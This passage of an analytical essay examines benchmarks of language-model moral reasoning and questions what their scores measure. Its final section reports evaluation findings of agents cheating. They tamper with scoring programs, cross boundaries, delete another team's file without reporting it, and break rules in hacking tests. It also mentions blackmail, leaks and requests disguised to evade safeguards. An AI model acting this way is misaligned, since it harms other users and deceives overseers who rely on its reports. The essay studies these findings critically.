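R-Judge requires only a label from the model. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examines how models reason about harder cases and compares the results with those in mathematics and coding. It contains the 1,000 cases that Lazar discusses, including one about whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three people with training or experience in moral philosophy wrote its 23,018 marking criteria. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular consideration or to avoid harmful advice, and each has a weight from −3 to +3. Another language model decides which criteria a piece of reasoning meets.

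Chiu and colleagues applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models write before they answer. The resulting scores had correlations of between −0.245 and 0.216 with scores on four other tests: AIME 25 (competition mathematics), LiveCodeBench, Humanity's Last Exam and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. Chiu and colleagues conclude that ability in mathematics and coding can't predict moral reasoning.

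This seems to contradict the high correlations for ETHICS and R-Judge. One explanation is that weighing a dilemma differs from recognising a plain wrong. The models did struggle with the weighing, meeting on average only 48% of the criteria about connecting different considerations logically, compared with 81% of those about avoiding harmful advice. However, there are strong reasons to suspect measurement error.

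If all 14 models were in each comparison, the 95% interval for the highest correlation runs from about −0.36 to 0.67. The moral scores also depended on the length of the reasoning, because longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion. The smallest model scored highest in three of the five model families, but after a correction for length, the largest scored highest in four. For most commercial models, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning, so they were comparing summaries with full reasoning.

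The scores for a model's reasoning and for its final answer correlated at just 0.21, or 0.47 after correcting for length. If we treat these as two attempts at the same test, the uncorrected score has a reliability of 0.21. Even if moral reasoning and mathematical ability were perfectly correlated, and the mathematics test were free of error, the expected correlation between the two tests' scores would be only √0.21, or 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Pro's visible reasoning, for example, identified 32% of the relevant considerations, the lowest figure of the 14 models. But its final answers came first when *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) scored those of 13 models, a partly different set.

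Model size also made little difference to Zhu and Lazar's scores on this test. The 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 scored 72.4%, and the 397-billion-parameter version scored 71.4%. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 69.7%, compared with 70.2% for GPT-5.4. The small models are almost certainly much weaker at mathematics and coding. So either moral reasoning needs far less general ability than those subjects do, or the test doesn't detect the additional moral reasoning that stronger models can do.

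### What the moral scores measure

Zhu and Lazar favour a version of the second explanation. They argue that the original test underestimates models because it penalises an answer for every consideration it leaves out, even though a good answer need not mention them all. They therefore had models write marking criteria, as the philosophers had, and checked how much of the philosophers' list each model's list covered.

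| Model | Human criteria covered by the model's list | Score for the model's ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The three stronger models had a clear lead when they wrote ordinary answers, but almost none when they wrote criteria. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have enough moral knowledge, and that models differ mainly in how they organise it in an answer. If so, researchers who scored only the answers would mistake more capable models' better use of values knowledge for greater knowledge.

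But the result depends on how generous the marking was. A list of sensible general points, such as considering everyone affected, might match many of the philosophers' criteria for almost any dilemma. Marking each list against the criteria for a different dilemma would show how much credit a model can get for such general points.

Zhu and Lazar next examined the human criteria. Each was supposed to describe something that most good answers would include, but GPT-5.4 judged many of them too specific. The researchers used GPT-5.4 and a second model to rewrite 44% of the criteria. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%, and the gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6.

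The higher scores don't settle whether the models reason well, because broader criteria are easier to meet. Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, scored 89.0% on the new version, so the test now barely separates weak models from strong ones. The dispute over how high the scores should be matters less for correlations than for judging how good the models are, because the 13 models ranked in much the same order on both versions, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

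Human scores would help to interpret a score of 70%. To check their criteria, Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful analyses of about 500 words each on 30 dilemmas. Analyses arguing for one conclusion averaged 53%, and those arguing for the opposite conclusion averaged 55%. Models that score 70% may do so simply because they write more, but it's hard to call their answers poor if experts working to a word limit score lower.

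#### Noticing what matters

All these tests give the model a description in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can pick out those facts themselves. Six models and a group of people with no training in philosophy gave answers about moral cases. Members of the public then compared the answers in pairs and judged which one better identified the morally important features of the case.

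On 12 cases from published research, every model did at least as well as the untrained people. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases that avoided loaded words such as "steal" and included irrelevant details. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model did significantly worse than people, while the other three did about equally well. The differences were moderate. Claude's estimate was −0.35 on a log-odds scale, which means that its answer would win about 41% of comparisons with a human one:

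$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.35}} \approx 0.41$$

Claude had done slightly better than people on the published cases, so its moral profile depended on who had to notice the moral issues. The tests of EVR had the same problem.

However, the human judges may not have been good at recognising moral skill, since they did not rate professional philosophers above untrained people on any question. The researchers had also picked the best human answer for each case, and writing style may have influenced the judges. The study did not test whether models that are better at noticing are also better at weighing and judging, so it can't show whether these are separate abilities.

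Moral scores can also change quickly with training. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning that rewarded models for meeting MoReBench's criteria raised their scores on the benchmark by roughly half or more. Some of the gain may come from learning what the criteria reward. If one company trained its models this way and another focused on mathematics, the correlation between the two abilities would fall, even if the way models represent them had not changed.

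### Agents that cheat

The widest recent differences between models are in conduct. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, such as by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. The test covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

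These rates don't show which models know that cheating is wrong, because the test records only what an agent does. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. The agent may have recognised that the deletion was wrong and gone ahead, thought that its instructions allowed it, or failed to notice that anyone needed the file. Only the last two explanations could involve a gap in judgment, and failing to notice might reflect a lack of attention rather than a lack of knowledge about values.

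Asking an agent about its own cheating doesn't settle whether it knew the cheating was wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute tried this in 2026 after models broke the rules in its tests of hacking skills. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates that include 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models called their cheating wrong less than half the time. The institute thinks some of them may have misunderstood what the rules allowed, but a model might also excuse its own cheating even if it would condemn the same behavior in another model.

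Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports a warning that such cheating is a bad sign for higher-stakes settings. Even if that is right, the warning is about predicting one kind of conduct from another, and the link may be weak. Wang and colleagues adjusted for general capability and found that AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with refusing harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards, but at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

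Researchers could connect the cheating rates with values knowledge by showing each model the file deletion as another agent's action. One version would state that a team was using the file, and another would leave the model to discover this from the records. A model that condemned the deletion only in the first version would have trouble noticing that the file was in use. If it condemned the deletion in both versions but still deleted such files itself, the problem would be in its conduct.
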